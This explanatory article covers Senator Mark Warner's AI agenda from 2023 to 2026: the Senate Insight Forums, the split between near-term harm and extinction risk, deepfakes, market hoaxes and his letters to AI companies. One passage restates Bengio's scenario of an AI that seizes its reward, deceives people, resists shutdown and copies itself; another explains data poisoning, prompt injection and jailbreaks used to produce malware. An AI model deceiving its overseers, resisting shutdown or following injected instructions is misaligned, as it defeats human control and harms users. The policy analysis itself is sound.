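# Mark Warner on near-term AI harms and existential risk

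## The 2023 Senate debate on AI risk and Warner's part in it

Mark Warner is a Democratic senator from Virginia. He chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the American spy agencies, from 2021 until January 2025, and has been its vice chairman since. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT had put AI on Congress's agenda, he argued that lawmakers should begin with a few concrete dangers. Others were telling lawmakers that AI could cause human extinction. It is still unclear whether starting with concrete dangers helps a legislature prepare for the risk of extinction or delays that work.

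Before entering politics, Warner made his fortune in mobile telephony, founding the venture capital firm Columbia Capital and investing early in the phone company Nextel. He served as governor of Virginia from 2002 to 2006 and entered the Senate in 2009. There he sponsored a series of bills to regulate technology companies, most of which stalled. One of them, the SAFE TECH Act, would have narrowed online platforms' legal protection for what their users post.

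### Extinction warnings and the reply to them

In this debate, existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The worry is mostly about machines, not yet built, that would outperform people at most mental work and that their makers could not control. Near-term harm is damage from AI systems that exist now or are expected within a few years, such as fraud, election deception or cyberattacks. Many people worry about both. The two concerns came to compete in 2023 because addressing them would take different laws, and Congress had rarely passed any law on new technology.

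The first big public warning that year was an open letter in March. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk, and nearly 34,000 people had signed by December, according to Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023). The heads of the biggest AI companies did not sign.

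They did sign the next statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released on May 30. It was a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signers. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google to speak freely. The statement did not call for a pause or make any other specific demand, which presumably made it easier to sign but also left legislators with nothing in particular to enact.

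Critics responded within a day, and some questioned the motives behind the warning. The Los Angeles Times, in *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023), cited an earlier argument by its columnist Brian Merchant that doomsaying about a product's power helps to sell it. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected a tactic that social media companies had used before, asking for regulation to gain a say in how legislators wrote the rules. Other critics objected to where the warning directed public attention. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist quoted by Salon in *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), dismissed the extinction claim and pointed to the "real, existing risks" of global warming and nuclear weapons. Researchers who study bias in algorithms argued that AI systems already in use were hurting people and that policy should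 address those systems first.

The argument from motive is weak. It fits a chief executive better than it fits Hinton, and a claim that is convenient for a company can still be true. The warning has also persisted. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that figure alongside Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%. Both figures are personal judgements that no one has a way to check.

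### The AI Insight Forums

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, said that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. He promised a series of "AI Insight Forums" instead, and held nine behind closed doors between September 13 and December 6. He ran them with Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democratic senator Martin Heinrich.

Warner, who was not one of the four, had been learning about AI separately. In June he told a Politico event that he had attended perhaps half a dozen bipartisan sessions on how AI works and how to put guardrails around it, MeriTalk reported.

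The first forum got most of the publicity. Its 22 guests included Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google, along with labor and civil rights leaders, and more than 60 senators came to listen. Each guest had three minutes to speak on a subject of their choice. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) cites an attendee who said that Musk and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt raised existential risk, while Arvind Krishna of IBM opposed licensing AI systems. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher on algorithmic bias and the only academic in the room, said afterwards that she had tried to stress harms already occurring.

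Schumer asked the guests whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and "every single person raised their hands," he said (Jalonick and O'Brien, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, 2023). The show of hands settled very little. Microsoft favored licenses for powerful systems, IBM wanted rules only for particular risky uses, and the guests had agreed to neither approach. Josh Hawley, a Republican who boycotted what he called a "giant cocktail party," told reporters that executives like the idea of regulation but balk at specific proposals. John Kennedy, another Republican, told Communications Daily that he was not confident the process would lead to meaningful legislation (*Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum*, 2023).

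Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected to a format in which senators sit there and "ask no questions," as Axios (2023) reported, and the public cannot watch. Schumer defended the closed forums, saying that private talk let people speak plainly. He intended the Senate's committees, not the forums, to write the bills.

Warner said that day that Congress should not repeat its approach to social media, which was to "let the techies figure it out, and we'll fix it later." Jalonick and O'Brien reported the remark alongside a list of stalled bills on children's safety, elections and privacy, a history in which Warner was personally involved.

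A week earlier he had been more specific, telling Communications Daily that elections and public markets were the areas of "immediate urgency" (*Senate Intelligence Preps Hearing on Potential AI, Election Security Policies*, 2023). He also declined to rule out a new agency for AI, but thought the House's Republican majority was unlikely to create anything new in the federal government.

Miller lists Warner among the senators who attended at least part of the later forums on November 8, which covered elections, privacy and liability, and on November 29, which covered transparency and copyright. He is not on her list for the eighth forum, on doomsday scenarios. Little can be inferred from this, because only two senators besides the four hosts attended, and Warner is also not on the list for that day's later forum on national security, a subject squarely within his committee's remit.

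### The eighth forum and the split over doomsday scenarios

The eighth forum, "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", met on December 6. Seventeen participants spent an hour on long-term risks and an hour on solutions. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, recalled the pause letter and said he wanted to discuss such dangers "in concrete and sober terms." One of his examples was an AI system that makes it easier to create a deadly new pathogen.

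He then gave everyone thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", the field's slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, and a matching "p(hope)". Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, gave a figure in the double digits. Stuart Russell declined to give figures, arguing that people will decide the outcome and so should not treat it like the weather. Russell also told Miller that several participants had answered zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with money at stake. Russell, one of the scientists worried about catastrophe, was thus accusing industry figures of profiting from denying the risk, the reverse of the critics' charge in May that companies were profiting from talk of doom.

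The written statements are better evidence of what the two sides thought. Janet Haven directs Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI. Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, argued that dealing with theoretical future risks "begins with addressing the ways AI is harming Americans now." She meant lost work and economic opportunity, heavy use of water and energy, racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits, and civil rights abuses in policing.

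Haven called doomsday a risk but objected to making it the main concern of Congress. She argued that no one can prove or disprove a claim about a future superintelligence, whereas the politicians who worked to prevent nuclear war knew exactly what nuclear weapons do to people. She also argued that laws against present harms would require testing before release, reporting, disclosure of training data and the option of not using a system that fails its tests, and that regulators could apply the same requirements to new dangers as they appeared. She pointed out that testing was how researchers had learned that generative AI could potentially help create poisons and bioweapons.

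Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, agreed with her about many of AI's present harms. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, wrote mainly about loss of control over AI, but he also cited deepfake nude images of teenagers as a harm already under way (a deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that passes for a real recording).

Bengio wrote that companies are trying to build systems that plan and pursue goals over long periods. Developers train such systems by rewarding good behavior and penalizing bad, but they cannot verify which goals the training has produced. A sufficiently capable system might come to treat the reward itself as its goal and take control from its operators to secure it. A shutdown would interfere with any mistaken goal, so the system would have a reason to resist it even without hating anyone, perhaps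 by deceiving people or by copying itself across the internet as a computer worm does. Bengio also described a slower way for people to lose control, in which organizations hand decisions to AI one at a time because their competitors are doing it.

He admitted that confidence about a danger is limited when nobody has reproduced and studied it in a laboratory. Still, he reached the opposite conclusion to Haven's. He argued that society can often wait to see the damage from a technology before regulating it, but that the consequences of AI could be too drastic for that approach. He wanted developers to bear the burden of proof, as drug companies do for new medicines.

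Both wanted mandatory testing, but they disagreed about when it should happen and what power government should have to intervene. Haven would test a system before anyone deploys it. Bengio would make developers of potentially catastrophic systems show that they are safe before full training, and would give government the power to halt development and the regulator an off-switch. If he is right about the danger, testing the finished system may be too late, because it might already be able to fool its testers. But his rules would use scarce political effort on something that may never happen if the danger is as speculative as Haven thought, while people keep losing benefits because of bad software.

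Neither side claimed that the chatbots of 2023 could cause human extinction. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, took a darker view than Bengio and called extinction the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving the control problem, but he wrote that present-day systems "do not pose an existential threat." After the session, Todd Young told the Washington Examiner for *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* that he wanted a way to measure the "many gradations in between" doomsday and its absence.

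Warner does not quite fit either side of this argument. He shared Haven's preference for starting with what AI could already do. But Mitchell (2023) reported in *Senate Intelligence Chair Warner cites AI security concerns on elections, public markets* that the "two greatest threats" Warner named to reporters that September were disrupted elections and lost faith in public markets. These concerns reflect his role as intelligence chairman, and neither is among the present harms that Haven listed. In his remarks about the forums, he neither endorsed nor dismissed the warnings of extinction.

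### "Until you put words on a page"

After the last session, the hosts handed the work to the committees, and Schumer promised legislation within months. Ten months later, on October 10, 2024, Warner spoke at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. *Senator Mark Warner on the top five risks for the next administration* (Golden, 2024) describes the event. Warner recalled that the executives at Schumer's forums had all agreed on the need for rules. "They all say they want regulation until you put words on a page," he said, according to MeriTalk. He had been telling the companies that they had to be for something. He also advised "don't hold your breath" for Congress to pass adequate AI regulation, whoever won that year's presidential election.

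Hawley had made much the same complaint on the first day, but Warner was a Democrat and, by his own description, deeply engaged with many of these companies. Warner evidently liked the line, which The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, quotes as "It's easy to raise your hand, harder to actually put words on a page." He had also seen seven companies make unenforceable safety pledges at the White House in July 2023. *Warner Calls on Biden Administration to Remain Engaged in AI Regulation* (2023), published by his office, urged the administration to build on those pledges.

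At the Atlantic Council, Warner said that the Europeans had overdone their regulation and that in the United States "we've done nothing." This was a slight overstatement. Gary Peters, a Democrat who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, had told Axios on the day of the first forum that several of his AI bills had already passed. But Peters had worked mostly on the federal government's own use of AI, while Warner was talking about rules for the companies that make it.

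## Elections, financial markets and fraud: the harms Warner wanted addressed first

When interviewers asked in the autumn of 2023 which AI dangers were most urgent, Warner repeatedly named elections and public markets. He told CNBC, in a report NBC New York carried, that AI could have "the most immediate disruptive effect" in these areas. The Hoya reported that at Georgetown University in November he described both as matters of faith and added that markets had received "a lot less focus."

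Warner paired elections with financial markets partly for tactical reasons. At a Punchbowl News event that autumn, he said that a "democracy alone" approach probably lacked "enough juice to get through," Grace Dille of MeriTalk reported. He seems to have meant that a bill on elections alone would fail, and he pointed out that both parties had shown great interest in both subjects.

### Deepfakes in an election

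When Warner warned about false election material, he mostly meant material made by foreign governments. His committee had investigated Russia's use of social media in the 2016 election, and on September 19, 2023 it held a public hearing on AI and national security. One witness was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Axios, in *Senate Intel gets in on the AI conversation* (2023), quoted Warner's opening warning about foreign actors who can generate "hyper-realistic images, audio and videos." Warner accepted that disinformation was old, but he said at the Punchbowl event that its speed and scale had changed, because a few people with the new tools could make what had once taken a large staff.

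Social media accounts then spread the material, which can also spread by telephone. Before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, voters received automated calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. An American, not a foreign government, was responsible. A correction helps little if it reaches voters after the polls close.

In his most detailed example, Warner asked The Washington Times (2024) to imagine a deepfake of an apparent election official destroying ballots, released on election day or the day after. He thought the worst could come in the two to four days after the election. Such a video could do harm without changing any votes if it persuaded the losing side that the count was crooked while officials were still counting a close result.

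He also thought Russia had more reason to try. In a January 2024 interview with NPR, published by KSJD as *Chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee has 3 big concerns* (2024), he said the new tools, together with the war in Ukraine, were a recipe for "a real problem."

### The fake Pentagon explosion

There was already a test case for markets. On the morning of May 22, 2023, a Facebook account that also posted QAnon conspiracy material posted a picture of black smoke beside a large building and claimed it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. The picture moved to Twitter, where the Russian state network RT and the financial site ZeroHedge posted it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). An account called Bloomberg Feed, which had a paid verification badge but no connection to Bloomberg News, also posted it.

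The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.26% between 10:06 and 10:09 and was positive again by 10:11, according to *Fake Pentagon explosion image goes viral on Twitter*, a Fox Business report published by the DP Tribune. Other outlets rounded the fall to 0.3%, and *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral*, an AFP report in the Deccan Herald, described a ten-minute dip. Treasury bonds and gold rose briefly, as they tend to when investors are frightened.

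Amateur and professional investigators had already disputed the story when the local fire department denied it at 10:27, 15 minutes after share prices had recovered. Nick Waters of the research group Bellingcat pointed out that the fence in the image blended into the crowd barriers and that nobody else had posted a picture of the blast. Experts thought the image was probably AI-generated, but nobody established who made it.

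Trading programs rather than people may have reacted to the fake image. *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market* (Marcelo, 2023) cites Adam Kobeissi, who edits a market newsletter, as saying that such programs turn headlines into trades within milliseconds. Despite the quick rebound, anyone who sold during the brief drop took a loss. Fortune (2023) noted that a manipulator would have had plenty of time to profit, though there is no evidence that anyone had planned to.

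It is less clear how much of this danger comes from AI. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report a bombing at the White House, and the market dropped 140 points within minutes (Gandel, *Tweet Retreat*, 2013). In April 2025 a false headline said that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. The S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion in ten minutes, then lost $2.5 trillion after the White House denied the story, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. Both hoaxes were a line of text. A source that traders trust, as in the first, or news they badly want to hear, as in the second, seems to matter more than a convincing picture.

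Still, the flaws that gave the Pentagon picture away in 2023 are getting rarer. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a paper on image generators, lists legible signs and recognizable local details among the features that now make fake emergency pictures credible. Fake news can also mislead AI systems. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested systems that search the news and forecast share prices. In one trial, a system's search turned up a planted article, and seven of its eight forecasts then pointed down, with an average of minus 2.4%. A fund that traded on such forecasts could lose money because of a fake article that no human had read.

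### Fraud by cloned voice or video

Impersonation fraud usually has one victim at a time. The fraudster takes a recording of someone's voice, often from social media, and uses a cloning program to generate new speech in that voice. The fraudster then phones a parent about an invented emergency, or an employee about an urgent payment the boss supposedly wants. The victim recognizes the voice and has no time to check. A share price can recover when the truth comes out, but a victim who has sent money may never get it back.

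Warner said much less about cloned-voice scams than about elections and markets. He left them out of his 2023 rankings, and his bill that year dealt with fraud against investors. In July 2026 he told the Senate that AI "makes it easier than ever to generate convincing fraud," in a speech his office published as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026). But none of the six bills in the accompanying booklet, *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), is aimed at such scams. Two other senators, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican, sponsored a bill against using AI to impersonate anyone with intent to defraud.

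### The case for small laws

Warner set out his legislative strategy in an interview with POLITICO in September 2023. POLITICO Tech, in *Sen. Mark Warner's big AI idea is to think small*, summed up his pitch as "Be less ambitious." Congress had spent years failing to regulate social media. A broad AI bill might fail too, whereas a small law would at least prove that Congress could act. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Senate Intelligence Committee Chair Calls for Narrow AI Reforms Before Comprehensive Efforts* (2023), lists deepfake labels among the measures he discussed, though he wanted to look closely at the problems of letting companies apply them.

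Warner argued for narrow laws because of what Congress could manage, not because he thought the dangers were small. In May he had told Schneider, the host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that if Congress handled AI as it had handled social media, "we're screwed" (*Sen. Warner on the RESTRICT Act, AI, Bipartisanship on China*). He also hoped to keep colleagues from proposing rules that would "go too far or be laughed at as being naïve."

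Warner's wording sometimes blurred the distinction between near-term harms and existential risk. In 2023 he called the danger to elections and markets an "almost existential threat tomorrow." Neither danger is an existential risk in the usual sense. Share prices recovered from the Pentagon hoax in about five minutes, and a country can hold another election. The phrase makes more sense as a claim about institutions, since a democracy in which losers no longer believe any result may not be able to repair itself. The important word is probably "tomorrow," because Warner was applying the urgency of the extinction debate to more immediate harms. This made two very different kinds of loss sound alike.

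Warner did not directly discuss extinction in the ChinaTalk interview. He came closest when he said that the "technology doomsayers" had left him "a bit terrified" and that he was still working out where he fitted on that continuum. POLITICO's summary of its podcast does not mention the subject either. A month after the ChinaTalk interview, in the One Decision podcast episode *US Senate Intelligence Chairman on Latest Threats from China and AI* (2023), he was asked whether AI could threaten people physically or whether that was science fiction. He replied that "true kind of thinking AI" was "still along the path," then talked about people who were already using chatbots to diagnose their own illnesses. His reply gave a vague idea of timing, but not of how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

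### Labels, penalties and the market bill

According to GU Politics, in *Senator Mark Warner Discusses AI and Democracy on the Hilltop*, Warner told the Georgetown audience that he was working on legislation to require some indication when a political advertisement had been altered, and that watermarking manipulated material would be a step in the right direction. Labels work only if the maker or the platform applies them, and a foreign intelligence service has no reason to label its fakes. They are more useful for honest campaigns and for catching fakes made with mainstream products that mark their output automatically.

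Warner had a fuller plan for financial markets. In December 2023, he and Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act. The bill gave the main role to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of federal regulators that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. The council would have 180 days to report on AI threats, including faked events and likenesses, and on gaps in existing rules. Regulators and private firms would also rehearse their response to an AI-driven disruption.

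The bill would also raise penalties under existing securities law. Warner's office, in *Warner, Kennedy Introduce Legislation to Require Financial Regulators to Respond* (2023), described triple penalties for violations in which AI is used. The bill's text is narrower, allowing a civil penalty of up to three times the normal amount only when the violation involves "machine-manipulated media." A false headline typed by a person, like the one in 2025, would not qualify.

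The bill's liability clause might have mattered more. Securities fraud cases generally depend on the defendant's state of mind, and a trading program has none in the legal sense. The clause would treat whoever deployed an AI model as having the required state of mind for whatever the model did, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation, such as enforcing written compliance policies. This would stop a firm from blaming its software, but it would not help against someone like the unidentified maker of the Pentagon image. Heavier penalties deter only people who expect to be caught, so the rehearsals were the more practical part of the bill for dealing with anonymous or foreign hoaxers.

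The bill did not advance in that Congress. Warner and Kennedy reintroduced it on August 6, 2026, according to the Senate's record of the bill. *FAIRR Act*, a summary by the legislative tracking service PRIA, describes two additions: the council's report would cover autonomous agents, and the Securities and Exchange Commission would have 180 days to write rules on how brokers, dealers and other market participants test and supervise their AI.

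By then Warner's financial worries extended beyond fake pictures to AI agents. In June 2026 he urged the Treasury to clarify the rules for agents in financial services, in a letter his office announced in *Ahead of Hearing with Secretary Bessent, Warner Encourages Treasury to Better Understand* (2026). The AI AGENT Act in his July framework would require consumer agents, which may have access to a user's email and credit cards, to act loyally for that user. PYMNTS, in *Top Democrat Unveils Broad AI Agenda With Focus on Financial Risk*, expected the bill to raise questions for banks about who is responsible when an agent starts a payment.

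### The 2024 forecast and what followed

At the Punchbowl event, Warner said that "2016 would be child's play compared to 2024." But in a March 2026 letter to 17 technology companies, he conceded that the fake Biden calls and the media manipulation against a vice-presidential candidate, which was attributed to Russia, had "largely failed" to affect the elections in a meaningful way. His office published the letter in *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026).

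Warner compared 2024 with 2016 to warn of damage, and by his own account the damage was slight. His literal forecast, however, was about the number of deepfakes and the speed of making them, and it may have been right about both. The warnings and the companies' precautions may also have helped limit the damage, though this is hard to test because we can't observe the same election without them. Many of the companies had signed an accord against deceptive election AI in 2024, and Warner called such voluntary efforts "some of the only meaningful interventions" available.

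Warner responded by renewing the warning. He wrote that AI products had improved greatly since 2024 and that the federal government had abruptly cut back its resources. Both are reasonable grounds for concern, but AI products will have improved before every election, so improvement alone doesn't show when deepfakes will start to matter.

He had a recent example from the 2026 midterm campaign. A week before the letters, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, had released AI-generated videos of a sitting senator and a Senate candidate. His 2023 warnings had centered on foreign governments, but now a major American party was openly using the technique. The videos are good evidence that synthetic video had become an ordinary campaign tool, though not that they changed any votes.

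In the letters, Warner asked AI companies to attach watermarks and tamper-resistant records of origin to what their products make, share their detection tools, and open rapid channels for journalists to check suspicious recordings. He asked platforms to screen uploads for those watermarks and records and to keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules. Compliance was voluntary, and he wrote that voluntary measures were "no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation." Congress had still not passed the small law on election deepfakes that he had called for two and a half years earlier.

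### Did narrow bills pass more easily?

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. It is the only enacted law in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of AI bills last updated on August 3, 2026.

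Klobuchar's Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act is about as narrow. It would ban materially deceptive AI media about federal candidates when the distributor means to influence an election or raise money. A group of senators first introduced it, with Republican support, in September 2023. Almost three years later, Steptoe still listed it as only introduced, along with several newer election bills and the bills against AI fraud.

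A narrow scope was not enough for a bill to make progress, and its subject seems to have mattered more. The other deepfake bill that advanced, the DEFIANCE Act, passed the Senate in January 2026 and would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. Like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, it deals with intimate images, which have identifiable victims and almost no public defenders. Election deepfakes are political speech, which American courts protect strongly, and the legislators who would vote on a ban belong to parties that may want to use them, as the Republican committee's videos showed. Warner's theory fits the TAKE IT DOWN Act well, but elections and financial markets, the two subjects he picked, were harder to legislate on than he had hoped.

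Warner also argued that a small success would show Congress it could act. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was such a success, but more than fourteen months later Steptoe's list had no second law on it. That is a short time for Congress, but there is little sign so far that the first law made a second one easier to pass.

### Preparing for harms that have not happened

People who worry about catastrophic AI have a more basic objection to starting with visible harms. The Pentagon hoax troubled investors for a few minutes, and regulators learned something from it. Legislators can learn about fake pictures this way, but not about a danger whose first full example might be irreversible, which is why Bengio wanted developers to prove safety in advance. Warner came close to making this point in his July 2026 speech, when he said that the worst national security failures tend to happen when the government sees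 a threat coming but does nothing about it "until after a crisis."

Warner can reasonably reply that Congress was unlikely to pass a good broad law in 2023, so pursuing a narrow one did not mean giving up a broad one. Narrow laws can also build habits needed to handle severe risks. His market bill, for example, would have required regulators to look for threats in advance and rehearse for them, and would have held deployers responsible for their systems' behavior.

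The reply is strongest for bills of that kind. A rule about labels on political advertisements would not help the government judge whether a new model is dangerous. Even the best narrow bill prepares no one until Congress passes it, and Congress had not passed Warner's by August 2026.

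## Cybersecurity and Warner's response to the voluntary White House commitments

Warner first addressed AI cybersecurity by writing to companies instead of drafting a bill. On April 26, 2023, almost five weeks before the one-sentence extinction statement, he sent letters to the chief executives of ten companies. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, the image-generation companies Midjourney and Stability AI, Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Percipient.ai, which makes image-analysis software. His office published the text in *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Prioritize Security and Prevent Malicious Misuse* (2023). He asked 16 questions, requested answers by May 26, and told the companies that "some level of regulation is necessary in this field."

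### Attacks on AI systems and attacks made with them

One of the two security problems Warner raised was that attackers can target the AI system itself. A language model learns from text, much of it from websites that its developer does not control. Warner used the term "data supply chain" for the origin, quality and accuracy of this material. In a data poisoning attack, someone tampers with the material, for example by planting pages that teach the model to give a wrong answer whenever a certain phrase comes up. A programmer can usually fix an ordinary bug by changing the faulty lines of code, but training spreads the effects of poisoned data across the whole model, so the developer may have to train it again.

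An adversarial example is an input designed to make a finished model fail. Warner also asked about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a chatbot will read, such as a web page. The chatbot may then follow them as if its user had typed them. He asked how the companies prevented unauthorized access to their models. A thief who copies a model's files can run it without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot get it back.

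Warner was especially worried about companies that build someone else's model into a larger system, often "without fully mapping dependencies and downstream implications." If a bank and a hospital both rely on one supplier's model, an attack on the supplier can reach both. He therefore asked how each developer would alert customers who had built its model into their own products.

The other problem was that people can use AI to attack others. In the six months before the letters, researchers had repeatedly bypassed the rules of public chatbots with what Warner called "clever (and often foreseeable) prompts." The chatbots then produced malware, which is software that damages or spies on a computer, and phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening infected files. By calling many of the prompts foreseeable, Warner was criticizing the companies, which could have tried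 such prompts before release.

This second problem is harder for a developer to solve. Ordinary security work helps protect a model from theft, but a criminal and someone hired to test a company's defenses may send identical requests for code that exploits a software flaw.

### What seven companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the voluntary commitments on July 21, 2023. The companies promised security testing, "carried out in part by independent experts," for major risks such as those to biosecurity and cybersecurity, according to O'Brien and Miller (2023, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*). The companies also promised ways for people to report vulnerabilities, watermarks to help identify AI-made images, and public reports on their technology's flaws and risks, including its effects on fairness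 and bias.

Nothing enforced the commitments, since the companies named no auditor and accepted no penalty for breaking them. James Steyer, who runs the nonprofit Common Sense Media, said that history suggested many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. Warner's later letters described the commitments as applying mainly to the companies' most advanced products, and some commitments as applying only to the largest models.

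Warner responded the same day in *Statement of U.S. Sen. Mark R. Warner on White House Action* (2023), calling the pledges "a step in the right direction" but saying that "we need more than industry commitments." He said vendors talked about safety but had repeatedly rushed out products that were exploitable, unreliable and easy to misuse. Other businesses were already building those products into consumer finance and critical infrastructure.

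### The case for covering less capable models

Three days later, Sen. Mark Warner wrote to President Biden. In the letter, which his office published, he applauded the pledges and said they could materially reduce a range of risks, but he objected to their scope. He wrote that less capable models were also open to misuse and attack, and that the companies did not seem inclined to extend their promises to those models or to the ones they had released as open source. He argued that because more people use these models, they "can produce the most frequent examples of misuse and compromise."

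Warner gave no figures for this, but it is plausible. If one user in 100,000 is a fraudster, a cheap model with 100 million users has 1,000 fraudsters, most of whom need only fluent text. Abuse of open-source models is harder to stop. The operator of an online chatbot can close an abuser's account or repair a filter, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can strip out its safeguards. Checks before release therefore matter more for open-source models, and Warner thought they would benefit from pre-release commitments like those of July 21.

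Warner asked the administration to get the companies to extend all of their commitments to less capable models. He also asked it to seek "lightweight consumer-facing commitments" to prevent the worst abuses through development practices, licensing terms and monitoring after release. The abuses he listed were sexual images made without consent, social scoring (rating people by their behavior), real-time facial recognition without legal safeguards, and the spread of the means to carry out cyberattacks or produce biological or chemical agents. These measures suit online services better than open-source models, because developers cannot monitor a model running on someone else's computer and criminals will ignore the license.

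The biological and chemical agents stand out on this list because a single successful biological attack could be a catastrophe, whereas most of the letter concerns misuse that is frequent and limited in scale. Warner's near-term agenda therefore already included a potentially catastrophic risk in July 2023, eight weeks after the extinction statement. The companies had just promised to test for biosecurity risks, but Warner wanted them to keep monitoring for those risks after release. He was worried about a person misusing a model, and the letter does not mention Bengio's main fear, a system that takes control from its operators.

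Third, Warner asked for a better channel between the companies and the government. Vendors had "confided that they would not know how best to report malicious activity," he wrote. His examples included a suspected break-in at the company, a foreign group using a chatbot to refine malware, and foreign operatives making content to mislead or intimidate voters. The FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the intelligence agencies' center on foreign influence already existed to deal with such reports, but Warner thought the government had not fully activated them. In June his committee had approved a provision in its annual intelligence bill directing the president to draw up a strategy for working with vendors, their business customers and independent researchers.

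This was probably the most useful of the three requests. It required little, and people could agree to it without first settling how dangerous AI was. A company needs to know whom to call when it discovers a customer trying to make a pathogen, just as it does when it finds a phishing gang.

Warner described all of this as a stopgap. Responsibility "ultimately lies with Congress," he wrote.

### Thirteen letters in August

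On August 16 Warner sent the same requests to the companies. *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures* (2023), his office's announcement, lists thirteen recipients, seven of which had made the pledges. The letters to those seven were almost identical. He told Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI that their pledges put in writing many of the things he had asked for in April. He asked all seven to extend every pledge to their less capable models, and he added child sexual abuse material to his list of abuses.

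The other six were Apple, Databricks, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Scale AI and Stability AI, which had not publicly joined the commitments. In letters that Sen. Mark Warner's office (2023) released, he told several of them, "I was hoping to see your company included." He asked whether they were talking to the administration about joining, whether they already did some of what the others had promised, and, if not, whether they were willing to. He also asked whether they would go further and commit to preventing the abuses on his list, and what else the pledges should cover.

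Without a law, the most Warner could do through these letters was publicly ask why a company had not signed the commitments. That puts some pressure on companies that care about their reputation in Washington, but others could ignore him.

### The case for voluntary pledges, and for starting with the strongest models

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, welcomed the July pledges. Its director, Daniel Castro, and the analyst Hodan Omaar argued that governments and companies can create and refine "soft law," meaning rules without legal force, much faster than legislators can pass a statute. They thought working with industry experts would let policymakers oversee the most advanced models without hindering innovation. They also wanted the administration to press the European Union to drop its heavier approach.

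They were right about speed. The White House got its pledges less than three months after Warner's first letters, while Congress had still not passed his narrow bill on financial markets three years later. They also expected officials to keep adjusting the pledges as the technology changed, and Warner's July letter proposed a list of adjustments. But a company can decline any adjustment it dislikes, and is most likely to decline the costly ones, so voluntary pledges work best where companies already want to do roughly what the public needs.

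A separate argument for concentrating on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is that new abilities tend to appear in them first, so testing a handful can reveal a danger before it reaches cheaper products. Only a few rich companies make these models, so focusing on them keeps the burden off small firms. O'Brien and Miller reported that some experts and smaller competitors already feared that regulation would favor OpenAI, Google and Microsoft because smaller companies could not afford to comply. Had Warner extended every pledge to every model, he might have made that problem worse.

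The strength of this argument depends on the harm. It is strong for biological weapons, because the worst outcome requires a capable model and need happen only once, but weak for phishing or sexual deepfakes, because ordinary models are good enough. An ability that only the best model has this year may also appear later in a free, downloadable model that no pledge covers. Warner's list included both kinds of harm, so lighter rules for less capable models would have suited it better than extending all the pledges unchanged.

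### The 2026 accord

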